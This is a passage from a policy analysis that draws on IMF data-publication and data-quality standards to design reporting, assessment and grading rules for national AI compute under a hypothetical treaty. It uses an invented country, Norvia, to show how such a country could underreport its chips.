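All the national pages use standard formats, so IMF staff can collect release dates electronically. They publish a yearly report on each subscriber's record. Missing data, incomplete data and frequent delays count as serious deviations. For external debt and detailed reserves data, even a single delay counts as serious.

The IMF responds slowly to a missed date. For a monthly series, staff and the country's coordinator have three months to solve the problem before formal proceedings begin. Three months later, staff turn to the country's representative on the Executive Board, and after another three the Managing Director writes to the country's governor at the IMF. If up to three more months pass without a solution, the IMF posts a public note, about a year after staff detected the problem. The case reaches the Board a year after the note, and the Board can end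 the subscription. Anyone who reads the release calendar can see the missed date at once, so outsiders do not have to wait for the IMF.

Subscribers are usually punctual. Quast (2025), in *Behind Schedule?*, turned the IMF's records for 78 economies from 2006 to 2023 into an index. If L is the number of days the standard allows for a release and d is the number of days by which a country misses that deadline, the release scores

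100 × (L − d) / L.

Consumer prices are due within 30 days, so a release ten days late scores 67. Data that are at least 30 days late, or never appear, score zero. The average across all countries and categories stayed between 92 and 99, but its underlying trend has fallen since about 2017, from about 96 or 97 to 94 or 95. A country would score 95 if all its monthly data with a 30-day limit came out a day and a half late, or if one release in twenty never appeared.

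Emerging economies account for much of the lasting decline, although they nearly caught up with advanced economies during 2023. Government finance data are the least punctual, especially in decentralised countries, where several levels of government must supply figures. Compute statistics could have the same problem if they combined returns from data centre owners, customs offices and electricity regulators.

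Quast suggests that tight budgets help explain the decline. Government spending was under the most pressure in 2016 and 2017, just before punctuality dropped, and foreign aid for statistics in emerging economies fell substantially between 2013 and 2017. This evidence is indirect, because few countries report what they spend on statistics. Releases also tend to be later during crises. Past delays have some value in predicting recessions, scoring about 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, but they add little to a forecast that already uses past economic growth. A treaty body should look into a state whose compute reports start to arrive late, though the delay alone would not show whether the government was hiding something or its statistical office was short of staff.

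### Punctual and false

Quast's index gives a figure a score of 100 if it appears on time, even if the figure is false. The IMF monitors whether subscribers publish the required data on schedule, but its rules make them responsible for accuracy. The rules also require countries to publish their methods and enough detail for outsiders to cross-check the totals. IMF staff can act against a country that fails to disclose a departure from international methods, but only if they discover the departure.

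Argentina appears to have remained an SDDS subscriber throughout the years when its official inflation figures were false. It met the SDDS requirements in November 1999, and the IMF still listed it as a subscriber in January 2022. A country that loses its subscription has to apply again as a new subscriber, but Quast's list for the end of 2023 still gives the 1999 date for Argentina. The SDDS requires subscribers to publish consumer prices and gross domestic product, but when the IMF (2013) censured Argentina over both series, it had to rely on a breach of the separate legal duty to report under its founding treaty.

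A compute treaty that copied only the SDDS would have the same weakness, but publication would still help outsiders detect an undeclared data centre. If a state reported 300,000 H100-equivalents and chip makers' sales records suggested 500,000, the treaty body would know to ask about the difference.

### How central banks opened their books

Governments now publish details of their currency reserves that many of them once considered too sensitive to release. In the crises of the late 1990s, the published totals were often misleading. Anne Kester, writing for the IMF (2000), explained that some countries counted assets they had already pledged as collateral, or deposits in weak domestic banks that could not repay them in a crisis. The totals also left out contracts that committed the central bank to pay out foreign currency later. If a central bank reported reserves of $30 billion but had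 pledged $8 billion, kept $5 billion in failing banks and owed $12 billion under such contracts, it would have only $5 billion to defend its currency.

The IMF responded with a standard form, the reserves template, which it developed with a group of central banks. It lists the assets, the payments due in and out over the next twelve months, and the payments that might fall due, for instance under a guarantee. It lists pledged assets separately. The rules also exclude from reserves any assets that a central bank borrows from another institution just before the reporting date and returns soon afterwards, a practice known as "window dressing".

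Many governments objected because they worried about the cost of compiling the data and feared that disclosure would make it harder to influence exchange rates (IMF 1999). The Board settled on a template that required less information than staff had first proposed. Countries would publish the full template monthly, with a delay of up to a month, although the total for official reserves was still due within a week. They had to report the currencies they held only once a year, and could do so in broad groups. They did not have to publish estimates of how exchange rate changes would affect their option contracts.

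The Board approved the template in March 1999, and the first data came out by the end of May 2000. By that October, 43 of the 47 subscribers were publishing the data, according to the IMF's *Data Template on International Reserves and Foreign Currency Liquidity* (2000). The other four cited technical problems or a lack of resources. Adoption was far quicker than the recent expansion of the compulsory reporting list, probably because the crises had just happened and the countries had already chosen to subscribe.

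Central banks must publish what they hold, but they can still keep their currency purchases and sales secret. When the Board added currency intervention to the publication standards in 2022, it only encouraged countries to publish the data, and some directors wanted extra caution even about that.

### A schedule for compute

A publication standard for compute could start with four series. The deadlines below are illustrative.

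| Series | Closest IMF model | Frequency | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute installed in the country | Gross domestic product | Quarterly | 30 days | A range |
| Chips delivered, exported and retired | Official reserves | Monthly | 7 days | Net change, as a range |
| Chips on order for the next 12 months | Scheduled payments in the reserves template | Quarterly | 30 days | Nothing |
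| Large training runs completed | None | Quarterly | 30 days | Number of runs in each size band |

The treaty body would receive exact figures for all four. The quarterly total would be the full account, broken down by owner, and the monthly series would keep it up to date. The rule against window dressing would have to work in reverse, because a state near a threshold wants its total to look small. Chips that left the country just before the reporting date and came back soon afterwards would still count.

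The deadlines are tight because compute grows so fast. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. If a country's stock of chips grew at the same rate, its present size would be

reported figure × 2.5^t,

where t is the age of the figure in years. A figure of 450,000 H100-equivalents that is three months old would stand for 450,000 × 2.5^0.25, or about 566,000, today. With a threshold of 500,000, the country would have crossed it after only six weeks.

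A figure also keeps aging until the next one replaces it. If states published quarterly totals three months after each quarter ended, then just before each release the latest available figure would be for a quarter that had ended six months earlier.

| Schedule | Greatest age of the latest figure | What 450,000 would have become |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, three months' delay | 6 months | 712,000 |
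| Quarterly, one month's delay | 4 months | 611,000 |
| Monthly, one week's delay | About 37 days | 494,000 |

Only the monthly schedule would give the treaty body a new figure before a country that had reported 450,000 could reach 500,000. If negotiators had to accept figures that were three months old, they could still catch a country at 500,000 by lowering the threshold to about 398,000.

The 2.5-fold rate is an assumption. It describes worldwide sales, which can grow at a different rate from the stock of installed chips, and a single country's stock grows in jumps as data centres open. With the list of orders, the treaty body would not need to rely on a global average. If a state reported 450,000 H100-equivalents and another 90,000 due within three months, the body could expect about 540,000 by the end of the quarter, less any chips the state retired or exported.

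The SDDS procedure for overdue data would be much too slow at this rate of growth, because the country's compute would have increased more than sixfold by the time the Board took up the case.

### Security objections

Governments would object that these figures could help an enemy. An enemy could use the locations of data centres to target them and chip orders to infer future plans, and a sudden rise in the total might show that a military project had begun. The reserves template could be a model for a compromise, because it gave the public a detailed picture of what central banks held without requiring them to reveal each transaction. Under a compute standard, governments could likewise publish national totals as ranges and report locations and orders only to the treaty body.

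But the template also protected central banks through delay, which would work badly for compute. News that a central bank has bought dollars is much less useful to currency traders a month later. A data centre stays in the same place for years, so publishing its location a month late would protect it very little. The same delay would damage the treaty, because the total could cross a threshold before the figures were published. If negotiators have to make concessions, they should therefore accept less detailed figures before they accept later ones.

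The case for keeping a national range secret is weaker. If large data centres are as easy to detect as Scher and colleagues expect, foreign intelligence services probably already have a rough estimate of the total. Publishing a range might calm a rival that had overestimated the total, but it could also prompt a rival that had fallen behind to build faster. Central banks do not face quite the same risk, since a country with large reserves usually wants others to know about them.

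### What would reward publication

In theory, publishing economic data lowers a country's borrowing costs, because investors charge less when they know more about a borrower. Cady (2005), in *Does SDDS Subscription Reduce Borrowing Costs for Emerging Market Economies?*, compared new government bonds issued in dollars, yen and euros before and after countries subscribed. The spread, the extra interest a government pays over a safe borrower, fell by almost 20% on average, or about 0.55 percentage points. Cady and Pellechio's later paper, *Sovereign Borrowing Cost and the IMF's Data Standards Initiatives* (2006), covered 26 countries and put the saving at about half a percentage point, or about $5 million a year on a $1 billion bond.

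The follow-up also found that spreads fell by 8% for countries that joined the lowest level, even though that level did not yet require them to publish any data. Investors may have treated joining as a promise of better data. Or the countries may have joined while they were improving their economic policies, which would have lowered their borrowing costs anyway.

Glennerster and Shin (2008), in *Does Transparency Pay?*, tried to test whether transparency itself lowers borrowing costs. Between 1999 and 2002, the IMF gave countries new ways to be transparent, such as publishing its reports on their economies. Its existing timetable for those reports affected when each country faced the choice, so the timing did not depend only on how well the country was doing. Quast counts the paper among those that link transparency to lower costs, though it covers more than the SDDS. The IMF's *Transparency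 Pays* (2017) describes a later study in which the effect persisted after the researchers allowed for crises, IMF loans, changes in monetary policy and levels of foreign debt. Gonzalez-Garcia (2022), in *Improving Sovereign Financing Conditions Through Data Transparency*, also found a significant fall in spreads after countries joined. The saving is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and most of this research first appeared in the IMF's own publications.

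Selection is also a problem, because countries choose whether to subscribe. *Nothing to hide*, by Vadlamannati, Cooray and Brazys, examines why states subscribe as well as whether they comply. If governments with honest statistics are the most willing to subscribe, a good compliance record is weak evidence of how reluctant governments would behave, and a compute treaty would need to include those governments.

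Easier access to chips could reward countries for publishing their compute figures, since bond markets do not. Exporting countries could let states with a good publication record buy advanced chips without a separate licence for each order. This is a milder version of Belfield's proposal to sell such chips only to countries with certified regulation. The treaty body could also inspect states that publish on time less often, although Argentina's record shows why it should not stop inspecting them.

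Access to chips would mean little to the United States, whose companies design the leading ones, and would matter less to China as its own chips improve. Cheaper borrowing is also a weak incentive for some countries. IMF staff left SDDS Plus countries out of their 2022 analysis because they expected the standards to affect those countries' bonds less. Of the 29 countries in SDDS Plus at the end of 2023, 24 were advanced economies. China subscribed to the SDDS in October 2015. The United States had joined SDDS Plus that February, and cheaper borrowing can hardly explain its decision. Pressure from other governments may have mattered more, since the G20 group of large economies had asked for better financial data after the 2008 crisis and the IMF built its recommendations into SDDS Plus.

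The strongest incentive for either country to publish compute figures would probably be access to the other's. Each could agree to publish as long as the other did. This arrangement would be fragile, because a late or doubtful figure from one country would give the other a reason to stop.

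## Checking how figures are produced

A government can publish its compute figure on time every quarter without showing how it arrived at the number. The IMF uses its Data Quality Assessment Framework (DQAF) to examine how countries produce economic statistics. Assessors compare a country's laws, surveys and methods with the framework's list of good practices. IMF staff began work on the framework in 1997, and the Executive Board endorsed it in 2001.

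### From dimensions to indicators

The current version, the *Data Quality Assessment Framework* (2003), divides the prerequisites and each of the five dimensions into three to five elements, each with one to five indicators.

| Part | What assessors want to know | Elements | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Prerequisites of quality | Do the law, the budget and management support good statistics? | Legal and institutional environment; resources; relevance; other quality management | 10 |
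| 1. Assurances of integrity | Do officials compile and release figures objectively? | Professionalism; transparency; ethical standards | 8 |
| 2. Methodological soundness | Do the methods follow international standards? | Concepts and definitions; scope; classification; basis for recording | 6 |
| 3. Accuracy and reliability | Are the source data and techniques sound? | Source data; assessment of source data; statistical techniques; validation of results; revision studies | 10 |
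| 4. Serviceability | Are the figures timely, consistent and predictably revised? | Periodicity and timeliness; consistency; revision policy | 8 |
| 5. Accessibility | Can users find and understand the figures? | Access to data; access to metadata; assistance to users | 9 |

The third dimension is based on the principle that statistics should "sufficiently portray reality". However, all ten of its indicators concern practices, and assessors do not remeasure inflation or output themselves.

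*Data Quality* (Laliberté, Grünewald and Probst, 2004) describes two levels below the indicators, focal issues and key points, which contain the practical detail for each kind of statistic. The IMF's 2006 factsheet, *Data Quality Assessment Framework*, lists detailed versions of the framework for six datasets: national accounts, consumer prices, producer prices, government finance, monetary statistics and the balance of payments. All six share 22 elements and 51 indicators. A version for compute could start from these elements and indicators and add detail about chips and data centres.

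### Who sees a figure before release

The integrity dimension breaks down a broad principle, objectivity, into things an assessor can check. One of its elements, transparency, has four indicators. A statistical office should publish the terms on which it collects, processes and releases data, and disclose who in government sees the figures before release. It should also label its products as its own and give advance notice of major changes in methods or sources.

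An assessor checking the rule on early access would ask which officials receive the figures, how long before release, and where the public can find the list. The rule requires disclosure of early access but does not ban it. The IMF's *Review of the Fund's Experience with the Data Module ROSCs* (2003), which summarises the first 15 published assessments based on the framework, describes a wide range of practices. In one country, approved representatives received the press release an hour early in a secure room and could not contact anyone until it was public. Another country allowed no early access. In a few, senior officials and even some private users saw selected statistics before publication.

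Early access would be especially risky for a figure that triggers obligations. Suppose a country's draft total is 510,000 H100-equivalents and the treaty's threshold is 500,000. A minister who saw the draft two weeks early could press the office to reclassify 15,000 as retired, and the published total would be 495,000. An hour's access in a locked room would leave no time for that. A compute treaty should therefore limit early access as well as require its disclosure. The statistical office should send its figure to the treaty body and its own government at the same time.

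### How an assessment works

Assessors apply the DQAF in the data module of the Reports on the Observance of Standards and Codes (ROSCs), a series that covers twelve areas, including accounting and banking supervision. The IMF prepares and publishes these reports at the member's request, according to its *Reports on the Observance of Standards and Codes (ROSCs)*. For a data module, a team of experts spends about two weeks in the country. They study internal procedures as well as publications, and ask investment banks, rating agencies and research institutes for their views on the data.

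The assessors rate each practice as observed, largely observed, largely not observed or not observed by the country's statisticians. Whether a formal procedure exists does not determine the rating, because a country may achieve the same purpose in another way, and officials may ignore a procedure that does exist.

*Data and Statistics at the IMF* (Jerven 2016), a background paper for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (IEO), explains that IMF headquarters also compares the ratings with earlier ones for similar countries. The standard therefore varies with the peer group, and the IMF does not use the ratings to rank countries. This approach suits advice to a government but would cause disputes under a treaty, because two states with identical practices could receive different ratings. The United States would also have hardly any peers in compute.

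The team discusses its draft with the government before leaving, and several rounds of comments follow. The final report contains a summary, the government's response and a detailed assessment of each dataset. The IMF publishes it only if the government agrees. By the end of 2002, the Board had received 32 data modules, some of them older than the DQAF, and the IMF had published 29. The three unpublished reports covered Bangladesh, South Korea and Russia.

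Publication took almost seven months on average after the mission, ranging from 92 days for Hungary to 393 days for Costa Rica. This delay would matter less for an assessment of a compute statistics office than for the compute total itself, because laws and survey methods usually change more slowly than the number of chips.

Most governments considered the assessments fair, and many asked for technical help to follow the recommendations. A few complained that a report covered only one point in time and left out their plans for improvement. Published reports include criticism even though governments must consent to publication. *Burkina Faso*, the data module for that country, describes a fragmented and vulnerable statistical system whose national coordination council had failed to fulfil its mandate.

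### What the first assessments found

The 15 countries in the IMF's 2003 review ranged from Sweden and Italy to Senegal and Sri Lanka. All had volunteered, so probably few of them had something to hide.

On the prerequisites, most countries had suitable laws but too little money, too few qualified staff or too little attention to quality. Those with strong legal and institutional frameworks tended to do better on the other dimensions.

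Integrity varied more. Some statistical offices chose their sources and release dates independently. But in one country, the central office could not collect data until a minister had prescribed the content and the National Assembly had approved it. In another, outside influence seemed to have delayed an update to the consumer price index's weights, which determine how much each product counts. Several offices gave no advance notice of major changes in method.

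Most countries accepted international definitions but applied them incompletely, by leaving out part of the economy or putting transactions in the wrong category. Poor source data was the main cause of inaccuracy, especially in the national accounts and the balance of payments, which combine many sources. Only a few countries regularly did revision studies, which compare early estimates with later ones to learn where the early ones went wrong.

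On serviceability, most countries struggled to publish on time, except for monetary statistics. Most also had no revision schedule and did not clearly mark preliminary figures. On accessibility, the public could usually obtain the data but had more trouble finding explanations of the methods. Few countries outside the SDDS announced release dates in advance.

Monetary statistics were the strongest of the datasets, and government finance statistics were the weakest. Banks send their data directly to the central bank, which has ample resources and a simple method for adding them up. Finance ministries often left out public bodies beyond the central government's budget. For compute statistics, a few dozen commercial operators could report to one well-funded office, much as banks report to a central bank. But the chips of armed forces, regional governments and state universities would be as easy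 to overlook as their spending.

### Why full assessments became rare

Jerven counts 111 IMF data assessments, known as data modules, since 1999. The IMF carried out twelve to sixteen a year between 2003 and 2006, but far fewer after it cut its staff in 2007 and 2008. At the pace of 2013 and 2014, it would have needed more than a century to cover every member. By 2016 it had suspended the assessments, at least temporarily.

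The IEO's *The Current State of Play* (2016) blames their high cost. Almost all the officials who had taken part in one found it very useful, and some said it had helped their statistical office ask for more money.

The IMF's *Implementation Plan in Response to the Board-Endorsed Recommendations for the IEO Evaluation* (2017) promised a revised data module but left its pilot to the next budget. The IMF's *Review of the Framework for Data Adequacy Assessment for Surveillance* (2023) strengthened the yearly A to D grade. The grade is much cheaper, but it is not meant to judge whether a country follows the latest statistical standards. The IMF's 2026 manual still refers staff to the DQAF for that purpose.

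The Gambia's statistics bureau has posted a data module, *The Gambia Data Quality Assessment Framework* (March 2020), which covers social as well as economic statistics. Its summary refers to a publication system that the IMF replaced in 2015, so the work behind it may be older. The framework thus remains in force, but new assessments seem to be rare.

Assessments under a compute treaty could be more frequent. Ten national markets hold nearly all AI data centre capacity, so five assessments a year would cover each market every two years. Each team would also examine one dataset instead of six.

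### Assessing an invented country

Suppose a country called Norvia has joined a treaty under which any state with at least 500,000 H100-equivalents on its territory must admit inspectors. Norvia's compute statistics office reports 450,000. The office belongs to the Ministry for AI, whose task is to promote the industry. It compiles its total from a quarterly survey that asks commercial data centre operators how many chips they own.

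The survey misses 40,000 H100-equivalents that the armed forces hold. It also misses 30,000 that operators lease from finance companies, because the operators do not own these chips and the office does not survey the finance companies. The true total is 520,000, but the assessors do not know this when they arrive.

Anyone checking how figures are produced needs documents, because assurances can be unreliable. Jerven describes two 2013 surveys of African governments. When a United Nations commission asked whether they followed the 1993 System of National Accounts or a newer edition, all but two said they followed the 1993 edition. When the African Development Bank asked the same governments about five features that countries often fail to adopt, only two could confirm they applied them.

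The table uses the DQAF's elements and numbering, with O for observed, LO for largely observed, LNO for largely not observed and NO for not observed.

| Element | Evidence the assessors request | What they find in Norvia | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Law and institutions | Statistics law; data-sharing agreements | The office can fine operators that do not reply, but customs does not share import records | LO |
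| 0.2 Resources | Budget; staff list | Enough staff to run the survey, but no engineers | LO |
| 0.3 Relevance | Minutes of meetings with users | The office consults users every year | O |
| 0.4 Quality management | Internal reviews | One review in five years | LNO |
| 1.1 Professionalism | Rules for appointing the head; approval of methods | The minister can dismiss the head and approves every change of method | NO |
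| 1.2 Transparency | List of people with early access | The ministry sees drafts two weeks early and does not disclose this | LNO |
| 1.3 Ethical standards | Staff code | Staff have a code and know it | O |
| 2.1 Concepts | Conversion formula | The office uses the treaty's formula | O |
| 2.2 Scope | List of sites and owners | No military or leased chips | LNO |
| 2.3 Classification | Breakdown by owner | Foreign firms' subsidiaries count as domestic owners | LNO |
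| 2.4 Basis for recording | Rule for when a chip counts | Chips count from delivery, as the treaty requires | O |
| 3.1 Source data | Questionnaire; mailing list | Operators report only chips they own | LNO |
| 3.2 Assessment of source data | Checks on returns | Nobody compares returns with invoices or serial numbers | NO |
| 3.3 Statistical techniques | Treatment of missing returns | The office repeats a firm's last figure, which is too low if the firm is growing | LO |
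| 3.4 Validation | Comparisons with other data | The office has never compared its total with imports or electricity use | NO |
| 3.5 Revision studies | Past studies | None | NO |
| 4.1 Periodicity and timeliness | Release dates | Quarterly, within 30 days | O |
| 4.2 Consistency | Past series | A new formula applies only to recent quarters | LNO |
| 4.3 Revision policy | Revision schedule; explanations | The office cut last quarter's total from 440,000 to 415,000 without explanation | NO |
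| 5.1 Access to data | Website; release calendar | The public receives each figure on the announced date | O |
| 5.2 Access to metadata | Published methods | The notes do not mention the missing chips | LNO |
| 5.3 Assistance | Contact details | A named official answers questions | O |

If the treaty body wanted one rating for each part, the assessors could reasonably decide that Norvia had largely observed the prerequisites and accessibility, largely not observed integrity, methodological soundness and serviceability, and not observed accuracy and reliability. A single overall score would be a mistake, because the office could raise it without counting any of the chips missing from its total. With 3 points for O, 2 for LO, 1 for LNO and 0 for NO, Norvia's 22 ratings add up to 34, an average of about 1.5. The office could raise that average to about 1.9 just by publishing a revision policy,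 explaining its methods fully and recalculating its old figures.

The unexplained revision needs investigation, but assessors can learn little from its size alone. Laliberté and colleagues point out that small revisions can mean either that the early estimates were reliable or that statisticians ignored new data. Norvia's cut of 25,000 might reflect scrapped chips, a corrected double count or pressure from the ministry. The assessors would ask for the working papers and interview the staff who made the change.

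The missing comparison with imports is the most useful finding for the treaty. Suppose the assessors obtain import records from customs, subtract exports and scrapped chips, and arrive at 520,000. Then 70,000 H100-equivalents need an explanation, and Norvia may be above the threshold. But if the armed forces import their chips outside the customs system, the same calculation will give only 480,000. The assessors would then find the leased chips but still place Norvia below the 500,000 threshold.

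### Good practices and false figures

An assessment of practices can miss serious misreporting, as happened in Greece. The data module in the IMF's *Greece* (2003) included an in-depth assessment of the country's government finance statistics. A year later, the European Union's statistical office, Eurostat, reported that Greece had misreported its deficit and debt as far back as 1997. In late 2009, a new government revealed that its predecessor had grossly understated them again. The IEO concluded that neither the 2003 assessment nor the IMF's other reviews of Greek statistics had revealed how serious the problem was.

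Honest statisticians can also produce a wrong number. Australia's statistical bureau has a reputation as one of the best, but it admitted that a technical problem had distorted its employment figures for 2010 and 2011.

A country can also fail many of the indicators when its figure is exactly right. A small country with one AI data centre might have an official who visits every quarter, counts 12,000 chips and reports them, but no statistics law, release calendar, published method or revision policy. A sensible assessor would give credit for the visits, but could not assume that the official's successor would continue them.

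Defenders of the DQAF can reply that sound institutions make lying harder to do and easier to notice. In Norvia, the minister can threaten to dismiss the head of the office. If the head had a fixed term, and the office had to compare its total with import records and explain every revision, the government would need to falsify several sets of records consistently. More people would know, and any of them could expose the fraud. In Argentina, the government replaced the staff responsible for the consumer price index in January 2007, and outsiders began to question the figures soon afterwards.

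This is a good argument for independent statistical offices, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that a law may not make an office independent in practice. Greece passed a law to make its statistical agency independent as part of its response to the crisis, but the agency's independence was still a concern five years later.

The other weakness, which is more serious for compute, is that an independent office protects the figures from pressure on its own staff but not from false returns. Norvia's largest operators might want to avoid inspections as much as the government does. If three of them agreed to underreport, an honest office could compile their returns correctly and still publish a false total. Price statisticians can visit shops to see prices for themselves, and compute statisticians would need similar access to data centres.

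The IMF has moved towards checking results in one area. After several countries misreported their debts and deficits, it redesigned its separate fiscal transparency assessments to emphasize the quality of published information more than procedures.

A favourable assessment can also mislead the public. In 2014, Nigeria raised its estimate of gross domestic product by 89%. Jerven recounts that an IMF official endorsed the country's efforts to improve its statistics, and blogs then reported that the IMF had endorsed the numbers. But the IMF's Statistics Department considered the revision incomplete and stressed that the IMF had no authority to endorse such figures.

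When the IMF's Executive Board first discussed publication standards, directors wanted the IMF to avoid public judgements on data quality, so that nobody would think it was certifying good practice. A treaty body that has to certify compute figures could not avoid such judgements. It should at least issue separate statements about the statistical office and the figure, and include a margin of error for the figure.

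### Adapting the indicators to compute

By a rough count, 38 of the DQAF's 51 indicators would apply to compute without change. These include clear legal responsibility for the statistics, a legal duty on companies to reply, enough staff, impartial choice of methods, investigation of discrepancies, scheduled revisions and published documentation. Eleven others would need rewriting.

| Existing indicators | Problem for compute | Possible new rule |
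|---|---|---|
| Companies' returns remain confidential and serve only statistical purposes | The treaty body may need a return to decide where to inspect | Returns remain confidential, but the treaty body may use them for verification |
| The office discloses early access | Disclosure does not prevent interference | Few people have access, for an hour at most |
| Concepts, scope and classification follow international standards (three indicators) | No such standards exist | They follow the treaty's definitions |
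| Rules on netting follow international standards | A state could subtract chips it leases to foreigners from its total | No netting in the count by location |
| The office checks source data for sampling and other errors | It surveys every large operator, so sampling error hardly matters | It checks for missing sites and false returns |
| Periodicity and timeliness follow publication standards (two indicators) | Standards for economic data are too slow | They follow the treaty's deadlines |
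| All users receive figures at the same time and can request unpublished ones (two indicators) | Exact figures and locations may be secret | The public receives ranges, and the treaty body receives everything |

Changing the confidentiality rule would give companies more reason to underreport, because the statistical office could then pass their answers to a regulator and a return could lead to an inspection. The treaty body would therefore have to check the returns more thoroughly.

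The last two indicators do not apply directly to a count of chips. One requires statisticians to use market prices, but an H100 counts as one H100-equivalent whether it cost $20,000 or $40,000. The other requires accrual accounting, which records a transaction when it takes place rather than when money changes hands. A chip count includes no payments, but the treaty must still specify the day from which a delivered chip counts.

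A version for compute should also include an indicator for physical checks. Inspectors who start from an operator's list and look for the chips will find false entries but not chips that the operator left out. To find those, they also need to select chips in the data centre and look for their serial numbers on the list. If an operator has omitted 10% of its chips, a random sample of 30 would include at least one omitted chip about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). This check would work only in data centres that the inspectors know about and can enter.

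## Reviewing and grading a country's data each year

Although full assessments of statistical practices have become rare, the IMF still checks a country's data regularly through the Article IV consultation. Staff notice gaps, delays and inconsistencies in the government's figures as they use them to analyse the economy. A treaty body could hold a similar yearly review of each state's compute.

### From preparation to publication

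A consultation begins at IMF headquarters, where the country team, a group of economists from the department responsible for the region, writes an internal policy note on the issues it plans to raise. Other departments review the note. If the team expects to grade the country's data C or D, it has to consult the Statistics Department before it travels, and data problems should be a main subject of the talks.

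The team next meets the country's officials. According to the IMF's *Guidance Note for Surveillance Under Article IV Consultations* (2022), staff should discuss the economic situation, the outlook, the risks and the government's current and planned policies. Staff usually also talk to companies and civil society groups, who may describe the economy differently from the finance ministry.

Back in Washington, the team writes a staff report with an annex that grades the data. If the overall grade is C or D, the main text must explain how the data's weaknesses affect the analysis. For a D, the staff's concluding appraisal must discuss them too. The Executive Board then considers the report, and the IMF publishes it with the Board's views unless the member country objects. Before publication, the IMF can delete market-sensitive information and policy plans that the government has not yet announced.

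India's last two consultations show how long this takes. The dates come from the document packages the IMF released after the 2024 consultation (IMF, 2025) and after the next one (IMF, 2025).

| Step | 2024 consultation | 2025 consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Talks ended | 19 December 2024 | 18 September 2025 |
| Staff completed the report | 6 February 2025 | 6 November 2025 |
| Board considered it | 21 February 2025 | 21 November 2025 |
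| Days from the end of talks to the Board | 64 | 64 |

Economic policy advice is still useful after 64 days, but a stock of chips growing 2.5-fold a year would increase by about 17% in that time.

### Eighteen questions and a median

The grading method, called the data adequacy assessment, follows the staff manual that the IMF published in January 2026. The team answers eighteen questions about national accounts, prices, government finance, external transactions, and money and banking, including whether the figures agree across these sectors. Every question concerns the team's own needs. For example, the team considers whether the government debt figures have enough detail on currency, maturity and creditor for it to judge whether the debt is sustainable.

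| Answer | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | The data are adequate, and staff have a high level of confidence in them |
| B | 2 | The data have minor gaps that do not significantly affect the analysis |
| C | 3 | The data have notable gaps that somewhat hamper the analysis |
| D | 4 | The data have serious gaps that significantly hamper the analysis |

The scale has no failing grade. The manual describes even D data as "minimally sufficient" for surveillance.

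A spreadsheet turns the answers into scores, calculates the median for each sector and for all the answers together, and displays the results as a colour-coded heatmap. Each answer has equal weight because the IMF wants to treat countries alike where it lacks detailed knowledge of which weaknesses matter most in each one.

A median does not show how bad the worst answers are. In the IMF's sample heatmap, coverage of monetary and financial statistics gets a D, but the sector is rated B because its other three answers are B. Across all eighteen questions, a country could receive eight Ds and ten Bs and still have a median of B.

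For compute, this would be a serious flaw. Norvia, the invented country, has 520,000 H100-equivalents but reports 450,000, which is below the treaty's threshold of 500,000. Suppose the treaty body's staff ask five questions about Norvia.

| Question | Finding | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the figures arrive on time? | Always within 30 days | A | 1 |
| Does the office use the agreed conversion formula? | Yes | A | 1 |
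| Is the breakdown by owner detailed enough? | It misclassifies some foreign subsidiaries | B | 2 |
| Does the total cover all the chips? | It omits military and leased chips | D | 4 |
| Does the total agree with other evidence? | Chip suppliers' records point to a much higher figure | D | 4 |

The middle score is 2, so Norvia's data would be "broadly adequate". If the office then fixed only one of the two serious faults and earned an A for it, the scores would be 1, 1, 1, 2 and 4. The median would rise to A, the top grade, even though Norvia would still have a D for one of the most important questions.

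Averaging the scores would help only a little, because Norvia's original scores average 2.4, which still rounds to a B. Using the worst answer as the grade would expose the problem, but a state with a complete and accurate count would then get a D just for publishing late. A better rule would set timeliness and detail aside and base the grade on the worst answer about coverage, conversion and agreement with other evidence.

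Even a well-designed grade couldn't show whether Norvia was above the threshold of 500,000 chips, because a grade doesn't estimate the size of the error. Norvia reported 450,000 chips, so it would reach the threshold only if it had omitted at least 10% of its true total (450,000 ÷ 0.9 = 500,000). A D for coverage means that the omissions are serious, but they could be 5% or 15%. The same D would hardly matter for a state that reported 100,000 chips, because it would reach the threshold only if it had omitted at least 80% of its total.

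The grade is still useful for deciding what to discuss. A treaty body that saw two Ds would know to ask Norvia about its armed forces and leasing companies.

### Overrides and hidden factsheets

IMF staff can, and sometimes should, choose an overall grade that differs from the median. The manual gives the example of a country with high debt, weak fiscal data and good data on everything else. Its median might be B, but the team can choose a lower overall grade because the weak data concern the country's main risk.

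The rules for departing from the median are stricter for a single sector than for the overall grade. To change a sector's median, the team must disclose the original result in a footnote, explain the change and get approval from the Statistics Department and the department that oversees policy and review. To choose an overall grade that differs from the median, the team only has to explain its reasons, although other departments can question them during the normal review. Newspapers and governments are likely to focus most on the overall grade, so a compute treaty should also require approval when that grade differs from the median.

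Some of the evidence behind the grades is confidential. For each policy note, the Statistics Department prepares data quality factsheets that compare the country with others in its region and income group, on measures such as the age of the base year for gross domestic product and the size of unexplained gaps in the balance of payments. A cell is green if the country meets the relevant international benchmark or, where none exists, does at least as well as the median IMF member, and red if the country falls short or doesn't report the data. If the factsheets differ greatly from the team's answers, the team must explain why in the published annex.

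Staff may not show these green and red ratings to the government without the Statistics Department's consent, and the published report does not include the factsheets. These restrictions have some justification, because the information comes from several databases and may be incomplete or out of date. But a government that could see a mistaken red rating could correct it. Outsiders also cannot tell when a team has given a generous grade despite poor results on the factsheet, unless the team says so.

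A compute treaty would face a stronger version of this conflict. States would demand to see the evidence against them, while governments that had supplied intelligence would want to protect their sources. The treaty body could use secret intelligence only to decide where to look. It would then base its grades on evidence from trade records, companies and commercial satellite images, all of which the state could see and answer.

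### The staff's own estimate

When IMF staff distrust an official figure, they can publish their own estimate beside it. The manual requires tables to separate official statistics, data from other sources and staff estimates. If staff have estimated past data, they must explain in the annex why they did not use the official numbers. The manual also encourages them to describe their method when a key estimate differs significantly from the official figure.

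A sample table in the manual, for an unnamed country, has two rows for the growth of real gross domestic product.

| Fiscal year | Official growth | Staff estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2020/21 | 13.1% | 7.0% |
| 2021/22 | 12.0% | 5.5% |
| 2022/23 | 10.2% | 3.6% |
| 2023/24 | 10.4% | 5.1% |
| 2024/25 | 10.8% | 5.5% |

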